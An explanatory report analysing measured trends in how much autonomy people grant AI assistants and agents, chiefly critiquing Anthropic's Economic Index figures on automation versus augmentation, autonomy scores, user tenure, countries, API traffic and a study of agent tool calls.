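# Measured trends in how much autonomy users give AI assistants and agents

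## What it means to grant an AI system autonomy, and how it is measured

The autonomy of an AI system in use is the degree to which it works without a person's direction or approval. Autonomy became a practical concern when AI products moved beyond conversation. An *assistant* usually means a chatbot that answers a person's requests and leaves the person to act on the answers. An *agent* can also use tools to run code, change files, search the web or send messages, and it continues from one action to the next until it finishes or somebody stops it. The same language model can power both.

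Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies, academic researchers and survey firms began to publish data on how much people delegate to AI systems and how closely they supervise them. Several of the main datasets come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The datasets need careful reading because "autonomy" refers to different measures in different datasets.

### One report, produced three ways

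Suppose the manager of a small hotel chain wants a ten-page report on how energy prices have affected the business. In the first scenario, she drafts it with a chatbot over ten exchanges. She asks for an outline and moves two headings. She asks for the opening, finds it too cheerful, pastes in her own figures and has it rewritten. The AI writes most of the sentences, but she decides what the report covers, which numbers it uses and what it concludes.

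In the second version, she types one prompt asking for the whole report and accepts the result. The AI now does the task and makes the small decisions she had made almost without noticing, such as which years to compare and whether to blame the prices or the old boilers. But it still can't act outside the chat window, so its text has no effect until she copies it out.

In the third version she gives the same prompt to an agent that has access to the company's files, a browser and email, and is set to act without asking. It opens the accounts, downloads price data, runs the calculations, saves the report and emails it to the board. The AI's choices now take effect as it makes them, and half an hour may pass with nobody looking. A misread spreadsheet, which she fixed with one correction in the first version, now affects the report the board reads.

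Something like the first two steps appears in real data. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, examined sessions that produced a blog post or an article (Anthropic, 2026). The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chat and in Cowork, an agent product for a wider public. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session contained a single human prompt for similar requests. Prompt counts do not record whether the user approved actions along the way, so they cannot distinguish the second version of the hotel report from the third.

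### Four senses of the word

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes using an agent as delegation, in which a user hands over a task, decides how much autonomy to grant, and rejoins the work wherever they kept a say. This involves at least four quantities, which can change independently.

One aspect of autonomy is how much of the task the user hands over. The Economic Index tracks this with an *automation share*, the share of conversations in which the user gives Claude a task and either leaves Claude to finish it ("directive") or only feeds back corrections ("feedback loop"). Its counterpart, the *augmentation share*, covers conversations classed as task iteration, validation or learning.

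A user can delegate a whole task without leaving the AI many decisions. Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of the index, gives the example of "Translate this paragraph into French", which delegates everything but leaves the AI almost nothing to decide. The January edition therefore added an *AI autonomy score*, which rates from 1 to 5 how much decision-making the user left to the AI. The score doesn't always rise with delegation. In the January data, 64% of traffic through the API, which customers' own software uses to send requests to Claude, was directive, compared with 32% of conversations on the Claude.ai chat site. Yet the chat users gave the AI more autonomy on average. For example, a firm whose software sends in thousands of invoices to be sorted into fixed categories delegates the whole job but leaves the AI little to decide.

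Autonomy also depends on which actions the system must ask about first. By default, Claude Code asks before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 university students using a general-purpose agent, treats the user's permissions as a kind of program that specifies which actions the agent may take, under what conditions and with how much autonomy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that permission decisions varied with the scope, the risk, the task and the environment, and that people cared whether they could undo an action. Someone may, for example, let an agent read anything but delete nothing. A single rate of *auto-approval*, the setting under which an agent acts without asking, doesn't capture such distinctions.

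The last quantity is how long the system runs without human intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures this in Claude Code by the length of a *turn*, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy. A faster model shortens the turn by finishing the same job sooner, while a more ambitious job lengthens it. Session length is an even worse proxy because it includes time spent waiting for human input. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that agents in a study of Anthropic's own workforce spent around 80% of session time waiting.

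Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made distinct judgements about how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead and who should have authority over consequential decisions. A single figure for "autonomy" therefore combines judgements that people make separately.

### Scales of autonomy

Most published scales rank autonomy in a single series of levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this approach from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea machines to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

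Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They apply each level to the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the same model, tools and computer. An *operator* plans the research and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand. A *collaborator* edits a shared plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a *consultant*, the agent plans and does the research and asks for the user's preferences and expertise; the user can comment or pause the agent but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck or needs permission for a risky step, and an *observer* can only watch.

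Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving scale instead. Their six levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as the human in charge dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. They also remark that the field has no standard way of classifying or measuring degrees of autonomy, and the usage records likewise lack a common scale. Anthropic lists both frameworks as helpful background but scores single agent actions on its own scale of 1 to 10, while its Economic Index rates conversations from 1 to 5. Nobody has published a conversion, so scores on these scales can't be compared directly.

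### What a system can do and what people let it do

The autonomy users grant an AI system is distinct from its capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak agent can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) distinguishes four nested layers between capability and the autonomy granted: what AI can do, what products make available, what workers are seen to use, and what workers commit to AI. Evidence about an outer layer is poor evidence about the layers inside it.

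Anthropic concludes in its study of agents that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in use, a gap it calls a *deployment overhang*. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even a turn at the 99.9th percentile lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the five hours directly with the 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need for test tasks with no interruptions and nothing at stake, while the Claude Code figure is the time the agent took. An agent might do a person's five-hour job in twenty minutes, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure the size of any overhang.

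The autonomy seen in use depends on more than what users want. Anthropic describes it as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model contributes by stopping to ask questions, the user by turning off approvals or interrupting, and the product by its defaults. For example, Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier reviews each action for signs of destructiveness, so the user gets fewer requests for approval. If the company made that mode the default, the number of user approvals would fall immediately, even if users' preferences stayed the same.

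In the June index, Anthropic found that autonomy scores, on the scale of 1 to 5, were 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions served by Sonnet, one line of Claude models, and the company infers that the product probably matters more than the model. Although the Sonnet comparison holds the model roughly fixed, it does not account for differences between users. People who open a coding agent may be those who delegate readily in any product.

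### Where the figures come from

There are three kinds of evidence, with different strengths and weaknesses. The first is conversations labelled by a model, as in the Economic Index. These cover a very wide range of tasks, but researchers have to infer delegation from the exchange. *Who Delegates to AI?* argues that chat transcripts rarely show whether the user handed off a task or only got help with it, and that the configuration files in which people set up agents for particular jobs are better evidence because they record a commitment to delegate.

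Product telemetry, the records that software keeps automatically, is more exact. A coding agent can log when it started, when it stopped and whether the user pressed a key to interrupt it. These logs do not record why the user interrupted or what happened outside the product. Telemetry is also less complete outside a company's own software. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it cannot reliably link separate API requests into a single agent session. A person may later check the output of an agent that looks unsupervised in the API data.

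Surveys and interviews are the only way to learn users' reasons, expectations and opinions about what is proper, but the results depend on who answers and how well they know their own habits. For its June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of their sessions. This helps where people misjudge their own habits, but it doesn't make the sample representative. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of American workers.

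The logs behind the index record what people did, which may differ from what they prefer. Someone who would rather collaborate but delegates to meet a deadline is counted as delegating. Anthropic's public dashboard for the index nonetheless describes the figures as showing whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude".

### How a company counts conversations it does not read

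Much of this measurement depends on labelled transcripts. AI companies hold the conversations, but these contain private and commercial information, and there are far too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's approach, in which a model reads the conversations and staff see only aggregates.

For the January 2026 index, Anthropic sampled a million consumer conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the topic is, under instructions to leave out private details. Software directly computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns. To calculate a measure like the automation share, the number of conversations that received each label is divided by the total.

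To find out what people are doing, the system turns each short description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. An algorithm then groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few separate accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining summaries that still contain private information.

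Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew, and the system recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private data reached the final clusters. The system has no formal privacy guarantee, which is hard to give for free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from such output.

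Judging who made the decisions is harder than recovering a topic, so the 94% figure does not apply to measures of autonomy, and the checks on those measures are less thorough. Anthropic compared its new classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of chats whose users had given permission by sending feedback, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. It claims "directional accuracy" and says that none of the measures is exact. Errors can also be biased in one direction. When Anthropic checked a classifier that looks for human involvement in agents' actions, it found that the classifier sometimes detected involvement where there was none, so the published figures for involvement are upper bounds. The January edition also used a newer Claude model as classifier than the previous edition, though Anthropic expects the effects to be modest.

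Outsiders can read the prompts that Anthropic publishes, reanalyse the aggregate data, and try the same prompts on public collections of chats, but they cannot draw a second sample, relabel the conversations, or work out whether the error rate is the same for coders as for students. Even Anthropic's researchers cannot simply open the transcripts to settle a doubt. The published clusters also leave out small groups, so they omit new and unusually autonomous uses of AI while those uses are still rare.

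### Behaviour, policy and norms

Even an accurate count of how many people switched approvals off measures only *behaviour*. Some of them may have done so because an employer told them to, in which case their actions reflect *organisational policy*. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), drawn from interviews with people at 58 companies, treats "top-down automation" and "bottom-up experimentation" under separate headings, and the same log entry could come from either. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how much autonomy people do give and ought to give. If an engineer lets an agent change live software unattended while believing that colleagues would be appalled, behaviour has changed without a change in the norm. To detect the norm, a researcher has to ask what people expect of one another and approve of. Studies such as *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* come closer to this than logs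 do, but they record what individuals want for themselves, and many private preferences do not add up to a shared expectation. Researchers therefore need to ask whether users are granting AI systems more autonomy than they did and, if so, whether that would show that norms have changed.

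## Delegation and collaboration in Claude chat conversations, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has measured delegation on its chat site, Claude.ai, since the start of 2025. The automation share rose by eight percentage points in the first seven months, then fell by four in the next three and by another one by February 2026. Anthropic argued in January 2026 that the underlying trend was still towards automation. That claim is based on very few samples, and the size of every change depends on how Anthropic sorts five labels into two groups.

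### Five labels in two groups

A Claude model reads each sampled conversation and gives it one of five labels, or no label if none fits. The definitions below follow Anthropic's January 2026 edition. The first two examples come from the June edition, and the other three are illustrations.

| Label | What the user does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task, which it completes with minimal back-and-forth | "Translate this document" | Automation |
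| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude | Drafts a speech section by section and changes the plan on the way | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Pastes in a finished cover letter and asks what is weak | Augmentation |
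| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how a heat pump works | Augmentation |

The feedback loop fits awkwardly in the automation group. In the June edition, Anthropic describes automated conversations as ones in which Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user, but in a feedback loop the user keeps giving input. In a feedback loop the user corrects Claude's work ("make it more casual"), whereas in task iteration the user adds something of their own ("cut the second paragraph and lead with the boilers"). Many requests fall in between. Someone who sends back four drafts of an email may also have more control over the result than someone who reads one explanation and believes it, though the first conversation counts as automation and the second as augmentation.

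Subtracting the directive share from the automation share puts feedback loops at roughly 14% of conversations in January 2025, 10% in August and 13% in November. If feedback loops counted as augmentation instead of automation, automation's share would be 27%, 39% and 32% in those months, and augmentation's would be about 70%, 57% and 65%. Augmentation would then lead by 18 points in August 2025, the only sample in which automation overtook it under the original classification.

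The grouping also hides a shift within automation from feedback loops to directive conversations. Between January and August, the directive share rose by 12 points, but the automation share rose by only 8 because feedback loops became less common. Some of the directive increase may therefore reflect tasks that users already delegated but now corrected less often. That would still be a change in supervision, but a smaller one than a shift from collaboration to delegation.

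"Learning" has the opposite problem, because it counts as augmentation even when the user and Claude aren't collaborating. For example, a user who asks for last night's football score wants information, so the conversation fits the definition of learning. The augmentation share is better understood as everything other than task completion on the user's orders.

### The published series

Anthropic (2025) launched the index on 10 February 2025. Each edition covers conversations from some weeks earlier, so the January 2026 edition describes November 2025. In the next table, the figures up to November come from that edition, and the February split comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of reading notes on the March 2026 edition.

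| Sample | Conversations | Directive | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | More than 4 million in the study | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| 4–11 August 2025 | One-week sample | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | 1 million | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million | – | 44% | 53% |

The February figures are second-hand, but they agree with the main text of the March 2026 edition, in which Anthropic says that augmentation on Claude.ai increased slightly through small gains in validation and learning. The notes contain errors, such as a reference to "three of the four" samples followed by a list of five, and a significance level attached to the wrong measure. A one-point difference should carry little weight on this evidence alone.

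Anthropic also released data on 27 March 2025, after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The split between automation and augmentation is in a separate file in Anthropic's public data repository, *EconomicIndex* (2025). The January 2026 edition omits the March data from its written description of the trend, which skips from January to August. Business Data Solutions calls August 2025 the only sample in which automation exceeded augmentation, which implies that augmentation was ahead in March.

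Readers who look up the first report will find different numbers for the same month. eWeek's *Understanding AI’s Impact on the Economy* quotes the split as Anthropic first published it, 43% automation and 57% augmentation, where the January 2026 edition has 41% and 56%. The likeliest reason is a change of denominator. The later figures are shares of all conversations, including the few that fit none of the five labels, so they add up to 97%. The data documentation for the August 2025 wave, which Baselight reproduces, defines the automation percentage as a share of *classifiable* conversations only:

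automation share of classifiable conversations = automation ÷ (automation + augmentation)

With the rounded figures, this gives 41 ÷ 97, or 42%. But unrounded values such as 41.4% and 55.6% would round to 41 and 56 on the later basis and to 43 and 57 on the earlier one, so the two pairs are compatible and could both come from the same count of users' behaviour in January 2025.

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) compared 52% augmentation in November 2025 with 57% a year earlier, a fall of five points. This slightly overstates the fall, because the 57% excludes unclassified conversations while the 52% includes them. On a single basis, the fall is about four points, from 56% to 52% of all conversations or, allowing for rounding, from 57% to 54% of classifiable ones.

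### Explaining August, then explaining November

The edition that Anthropic (2025) published on 15 September 2025 was the first to show more automation than augmentation. In January 2026, Anthropic offered two reasons for the rise in automation: models had become more capable, and users had become more familiar with them. Both are plausible, because people hand over a whole task once they learn, by using a system, that it can do the task.

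The directive share fell by seven percentage points between August and November. Neither model capability nor users' familiarity with the models had declined, so if these had produced the August figure, they should have pushed the November figure higher. Anthropic had added file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and "Skills", which let users customise workflows, and it suggested that these features may have encouraged more collaborative use.

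This is possible, but the same features could also have explained a rise in the directive share to 45% in November. File creation lets a user ask for a finished spreadsheet in one prompt, and memory saves the user from explaining the background again, which should shorten a conversation. Anthropic presents no comparison of users with and without the features, or of conversations that did and didn't use them, so the product explanation remains a guess.

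The school calendar seems unlikely to explain the higher automation share in August. Summer holidays in much of the world might have meant fewer students and so fewer "learning" conversations, raising the automation share. But Anthropic reports that educational tasks grew from 9% of conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November, with no sign of a summer dip. It also found that the November rise in augmentation came mainly from task iteration, whereas returning students would more likely have increased learning conversations.

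A change in the mix of work is another possible explanation for the shift towards augmentation, but at most a partial one. Coding and related tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, as some of that work moved to other products. Conversations about other kinds of work also became more collaborative, though, and the shift appeared within groups of occupations as well as in the total.

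The change of classifier may also have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the August conversations and Sonnet 4.5 the November ones, and the two models might distinguish directive use from feedback loops differently because the categories are similar. Anthropic gives no figure for the effect of this change.

### An underlying trend?

Despite the reversal, Anthropic concluded that "the underlying trend is still toward greater automation" and that the August spike had overstated its speed. It based this on automation being higher in November 2025 (45%) than in January (41%), as was the directive share (32%, compared with 27%).

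Every version of the argument that automation is growing depends on the January 2025 sample. The other three automation shares fall from 49% to 45% to 44%. A straight line fitted to all four shares in the table rises by about three points a year, but the points lie so far from the line that a conventional 95% interval for the slope runs from a fall of roughly 17 points a year to a rise of roughly 23. The data are compatible with growing automation, shrinking automation, or a share that stays around the mid-forties and happened to be low in the first sample and high in August.

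In a random sample of a million conversations, chance error on a share near 45% is only about a tenth of a point, so the movements in the table are almost certainly real differences between those weeks. But each sample covers only one week, and the samples can't show how typical those weeks were. In footnotes to the March 2026 edition, Anthropic mentions that its February 2026 sample overlapped with its Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. It also mentions that coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on holiday, compared with 5 points where school was in session. There is no comparable account of what was unusual about the first week of August 2025.

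The February sample was the first new evidence after Anthropic claimed a slow trend towards automation, and it showed augmentation up by one point. That rise doesn't refute the claim, but two successive samples have now moved against the trend, and the claim depends even more on the first sample than it did in January.

### More collaboration and more autonomy at once

In February, augmentation rose slightly, which suggests less delegation, but so did the AI autonomy score, which suggests more. Business Data Solutions gives the average score as 3.38 in November and 3.41 in February. Anthropic confirms in its main text that the score rose.

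The score measures how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude, from "none" to "extreme" in the June edition's wording. It is one of only three measures for which Anthropic has the model reason step by step before answering, because this made the ratings agree substantially better with a human researcher's. A user can hand over a whole task but leave Claude almost nothing to decide, as with the request for a French translation. In a long exchange about a birthday party, by contrast, Claude may come up with the theme, the menu and the games, even though the user reacts to every suggestion.

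A small change in the mix of requests can therefore raise both measures, even if no user changes their habits. If a party plan (labelled task iteration, with an autonomy score of 4) replaces a student's equation (labelled directive, with a score of 2) in a sample of a hundred conversations, augmentation rises by one percentage point and the average autonomy score rises by 0.02. The changes that Anthropic observed were about this size.

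Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic later found that calculations, translations and simple questions and answers have the lowest autonomy scores of any kind of output, so a shift away from homework with a single right answer would raise the average autonomy score.

Other parts of the change in task mix would have lowered the autonomy score. Anthropic attributes much of the fall in the average value of tasks to simple factual questions about sports results or the weather, which leave Claude almost nothing to decide. The March 2026 edition also lists the higher autonomy score as a sign that tasks had become less complex, along with a fall from 12.2 to 11.9 in the years of schooling needed to understand prompts. But in the January finding, chat users gave Claude slightly *more* autonomy on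 more complex tasks, so lower complexity alone should have reduced the score. The change in task mix can reconcile the two measures, but nobody has shown that it explains what happened. Newer models may also make more choices on their own in response to the same prompt, which would raise the score without any decision by the user.

The size of the change matters more than its direction. Anthropic reports that the difference of 0.02 or 0.03 on a five-point scale is statistically significant, as any difference that size would be with a million conversations in each sample, but it is tiny beside the gap of 0.37 between Claude Code and the chat products. The score is also rather insensitive. In the November data, requests for help with software development called for 13.8 years of schooling and requests for help with everyday life called for about nine, yet the average autonomy score for both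 was around 3.5. The average is therefore a poor measure of a three-month shift in attitudes.

### Longer-standing users delegate less

Anthropic's March 2026 report found that Claude.ai users with longer tenure were much less likely to hand over whole tasks. It compared users who had signed up at least six months before the sample with everyone else. Anthropic had earlier suggested the opposite, that people delegate more as they gain experience.

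Business Data Solutions reports that 38.1% of newer users' conversations were directive, compared with 29.4% among users of six months or more. The longer-standing users had more task iteration (28.2% against 24.5%), more learning (24.7% against 21.3%) and slightly more validation. Feedback loops were about equally common in both groups. The five labels add up to 100% in each group, so these are shares of classifiable conversations. Combining the labels gives an even split between automation and augmentation for newer users, and 41.5% automation and 58.5% augmentation for longer-standing users.

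The two groups had nearly the same autonomy scores, 3.42 and 3.40, even though their directive use differed by almost nine points. This is further evidence that directive use and autonomy scores measure different things.

This finding counts against the idea that the August rise came from users' growing familiarity with Claude. If practice led people to delegate, longer-standing users should be the more directive group. Anthropic acknowledges that the result "pushes back against a hypothesis we made last year" about experienced users. An influx of beginners doesn't explain the rise either, assuming the gap between the groups was the same in 2025. Replacing every longer-standing user with a newcomer would have raised the directive share by less than nine points, but it rose by twelve. Explaining the seven-point fall to November in the same way would require about four-fifths of conversations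 to shift from newcomers to longer-standing users in three months.

Given this finding, the increase in sign-ups and the beginners brought in by advertisements should have raised the directive share in February, but augmentation rose. Either another change, such as the fall in coursework, offset the effect of the newcomers, or new users, longer-term users or both became slightly more collaborative. Anthropic gives no tenure breakdown for November, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

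The comparison can't establish that experience makes people more collaborative, because it looks at different people at one moment rather than the same people over time. Anthropic notes that people who chose to sign up early may have been programmers or other technical users whose habits were different from the first day. It also notes survivorship bias, since people who signed up a year earlier, got poor results and left do not appear in the data. If those who left were mostly people who typed one instruction and disliked the answer, the remaining users would look collaborative even if none had changed.

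Anthropic presents some evidence of learning by doing, but it concerns success rather than delegation. Longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The advantage was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users on the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, the kind of use and the country. Anthropic notes in a footnote that its tenure results are similar wherever it draws the line between new and old users. These results do not show that longer-standing users would still be less directive than beginners when doing the same task.

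Longer-tenure and newer users bring Claude different tasks, in ways that affect delegation. The requests whose users had the longest average tenure included revising manuscripts, fundraising for start-ups and AI research, while those with the shortest included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting party food. Manuscripts go through revision by definition, whereas few people go back and forth over a haiku, so some of the tenure gap must reflect what people brought to Claude rather than how they preferred to work with it.

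Some experienced users, especially programmers, may have moved the work they can most easily delegate from chat to coding agents, a possibility that Anthropic's two caveats don't cover. The work they still do in chat would then be the part that needs discussion. These users would look like careful collaborators on Claude.ai even if they let agents run unattended elsewhere. The tenure comparison covers only chat, so it can't distinguish them from users who delegate less overall.

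### Countries

In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that countries with higher use of Claude per person, which tend to be richer, had lower automation shares and lower autonomy scores, meaning that people there used Claude more as a collaborator and left it fewer decisions. The pattern wasn't statistically significant across American states, which are fewer in number and vary less in income.

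Differences in what people ask for do not fully explain this pattern, although coursework does make up a larger share of use in poorer countries. Anthropic notes in its June edition that earlier editions found people in lower-income economies using Claude in more automated ways, handing over work outright more often, even after accounting for differences in the mix of tasks.

This is hard to reconcile with the tenure finding. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic argues that early adopters still dominate the user base in poorer countries because adoption there is low, and that this explains the surprisingly complex use it sees in some of them. But across Claude.ai as a whole, early adopters are the more collaborative users. If early adoption were the deciding factor, poorer countries should show less automation than rich ones.

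The two findings may be compatible because the tenure comparison is between individual users, while the income comparison is between whole economies, which also differ in work, schooling, language and the ability to pay for a subscription. Anthropic mentions an argument from the International Monetary Fund that workers in lower-income countries may have less access to the skills and infrastructure that let AI support their work rather than replace it. Subscriptions could also matter, since someone on a free plan with a limited number of messages has a reason to put everything into one prompt, but Anthropic doesn't test this.

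A relationship that holds across countries also may not hold across individuals. In the index, Anthropic found that more sophisticated prompts went with lower task success across countries but higher success across American states, until it controlled for other factors. A high automation share in a country does not mean that its individual users are more willing to trust AI, but it does affect the worldwide average. If Claude spread quickly in lower-income countries, the global automation share would probably rise even if existing users did not change their behavior.

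### What the June 2026 edition changed

The original Claude.ai series ends in February 2026, and the June edition provides no new figures for the table. Anthropic says it rebuilt its data collection because chat transcripts no longer capture enough of how people use its models, now that many sessions are long agent tasks.

Earlier editions drew on samples of about a week, while the new system samples a slice of conversations every day and can track use by the hour. Personal use on chat and Cowork rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A seven-day sample averages over that difference, but seasonal changes can still skew it. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Daily sampling would show whether a figure like that of August 2025 was a brief spike or a sustained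 level, but the published data for 2025 don't cover the surrounding weeks.

The scope of the series changed at the same time. Anthropic now groups chat with Cowork under the heading "Claude conversations" and releases the data by month. The main new measure is the *artifact*, the chief output of a conversation, which a classifier sorts into more than 30 types such as documents, explanations and apps. The classifier found an artifact in 93% of conversations. For the June edition, Anthropic calculated the automation share separately for each respondent to its survey, from up to 20 sessions across chat, Cowork and Claude Code. An average of those figures would not be directly comparable with February's 44%, because it would describe survey volunteers using three products, while the 44% came from a random sample of conversations in one.

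The five labels and the autonomy scale still exist, but continuing the old series would require figures for chat without Cowork. Ideally, Anthropic would also run the old and new sampling side by side for a few weeks to show how much the change in method affects the results. Without that overlap, a five-point jump between February and May 2026 could mean that people had begun to delegate more, or only that the count now included an agent product.

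No later edition has settled the matter. Anthropic says the index's public page was last updated on 26 June 2026, and the newest work on its *Economics* page covers other subjects, including how scientists use Claude and what work robots can do. Coding had begun moving out of the chat window well before the chat series ended, mostly to products where the automation share is far higher.

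## Business API traffic and the move of work from chat to agents

Much of the coding that left Claude.ai moved to Anthropic's API, which customers' own software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic first published figures for API traffic in September 2025, when it classed 77% of records as automation. The share was still about three quarters in November but fell sharply in February 2026, while more coding was moving to agents.

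Coding agents divide a delegated job into many small requests, which the five labels of the Economic Index describe badly. This is a more likely cause of the falling automation share than people delegating less, which such a fall would normally suggest.

### Three samples of API traffic

| Sample | API automation | API augmentation | Claude.ai automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 77% | 12% | 49% |
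| November 2025 | About 75% | – | 45% |
| February 2026 | Fell sharply | Rose slightly | 44% |

Anthropic gives the November share only as "three-quarters", so the two-point difference from August is weak evidence of a change. Directive records made up 64% of the November traffic, which leaves about 11% for feedback loops. Anthropic (2026) shows the February decline in an appendix chart and gives no percentage for it in the main text.

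These samples leave out a good deal of business use because they cover only requests that developers send directly to Anthropic and exclude those sent through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex. The August sample was even narrower because its million records came from customers who accounted for about half of direct API usage.

Each API record also covers only one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, and the data doesn't link it to the requests before and after it. Suppose an advertising agency builds a slogan-writing tool on Claude, and a copywriter spends twelve rounds reworking one line. On Claude.ai this would be a single conversation, probably labelled task iteration. In the API sample it would be twelve records, most of which would look like an instruction that Claude carried out at once. This difference in what Anthropic counts probably explains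 some of the gap between 77% in the API and 49% in chat.

Much of the gap is likely to be real, though. Businesses use the API for work that needs no discussion, such as sorting emails into fixed categories or processing invoices. Office and administrative tasks rose by three points between August and November, to 13% of API records. API tasks also tend to be smaller. Claude estimated that a person without AI would need an average of 1.7 hours for an API task and 3.1 hours for a chat task. It rated 49% of API tasks and 67% of chat tasks as successful. Anthropic suggests that chat users may do better because they can clarify and correct as they go. Some API tasks may also look like failures because the record shows only the middle of an exchange, even though the whole job succeeded.

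Anthropic also compared the two products task by task in August. Automation outweighed augmentation in 97% of tasks in the API, but in only 47% on Claude.ai. Anthropic entered a zero wherever a label was too rare to publish without risking privacy. In the API, these rare labels were mostly collaborative ones, so the 97% is probably a little too high.

### Why the automation share fell in February 2026

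In the February data, augmentation gained only slightly, much less than automation lost. Every record counts as automation, augmentation or neither, so most of automation's loss must have gone to records that fit none of the five labels. That group already made up 11% of API traffic in August 2025, compared with about 4% of chat conversations.

One would expect unlabelled records in a sample with more pieces of agent sessions. For example, a programmer might tell Claude Code to fix a bug in a booking page. The agent reads three files, edits one, runs the tests, finds an error, makes a second edit, runs the tests again and reports back. The whole session is directive and has a single human prompt. In the API sample it could appear as eight records, and in most of them Claude is responding to the contents of a file or the result of a test. All five labels describe something a user does, such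 as giving a task or asking for an explanation. A classifier given only a test result and Claude's next edit may find no user action to label, or it may mistake the error message for user feedback.

Anthropic confirms that Claude Code had "grown to represent a large share of sampled traffic" by February, and that it splits coding work into smaller calls that are labeled separately. Anthropic uses this to explain why the ten most common tasks made up 32% of API traffic in November and still only 33% in February, despite a large influx of coding. The small calls spread that coding across many task categories. The main text doesn't explain the fall in automation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes it to a shift in how workflows are classified, which fits the evidence but is an inference.

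If businesses had instead brought people back into their workflows, augmentation should have risen by nearly as much as automation fell. Two workflows that at least doubled their share of API traffic also suggest that people were not becoming more closely involved. One is sales outreach, which includes researching potential customers and drafting cold emails. The other is market operations, in which Claude monitors positions and proposes investments. The evidence from these two workflows is weak because a task could make Anthropic's list with as few as 300 appearances in a million records.

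A change of classifier could account for part of the fall. When Anthropic used an older Claude model to relabel its August 2025 chat conversations, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the whole fall in the chat series between August and November, but it is too small to account for all of a sharp fall from three quarters.

The growth of Claude Code is the best available explanation, but nobody has published a direct test of it. Anthropic could test it by recalculating the February share without Claude Code, or by labeling whole sessions instead of individual calls. For now, the API series is a poor measure of trends in delegation, because the more of a job a programmer hands over, the more calls the agent makes without a new human request, and those calls can lower the automation share.

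### What agents do: a study of 998,481 tool calls

In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic examined individual actions instead of using the five labels. It randomly sampled 998,481 *tool calls* from its public API. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command, looking up a record or sending a message. Claude read each call with the instructions and conversation behind it and judged, among other things, how complex the goal was, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. It could also answer that there wasn't enough context to judge.

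About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

A person was involved in 73% of tool calls, while about three quarters of API records counted as automation. Both can be true because someone who hands over a whole task may still approve steps or answer questions. The samples also differ, since many API requests, such as a request for a translation, involve no tools and so could not appear in the study of agents.

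Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because its classifier's mistakes were almost always to count a person as involved who wasn't. A transcript can include the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a reader whose comment the agent is screening for a news site. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate in the main post. It describes the mistake as happening "sometimes" in one footnote and "often" in another, and the second footnote also applies the caution to the 80% figure for safeguards.

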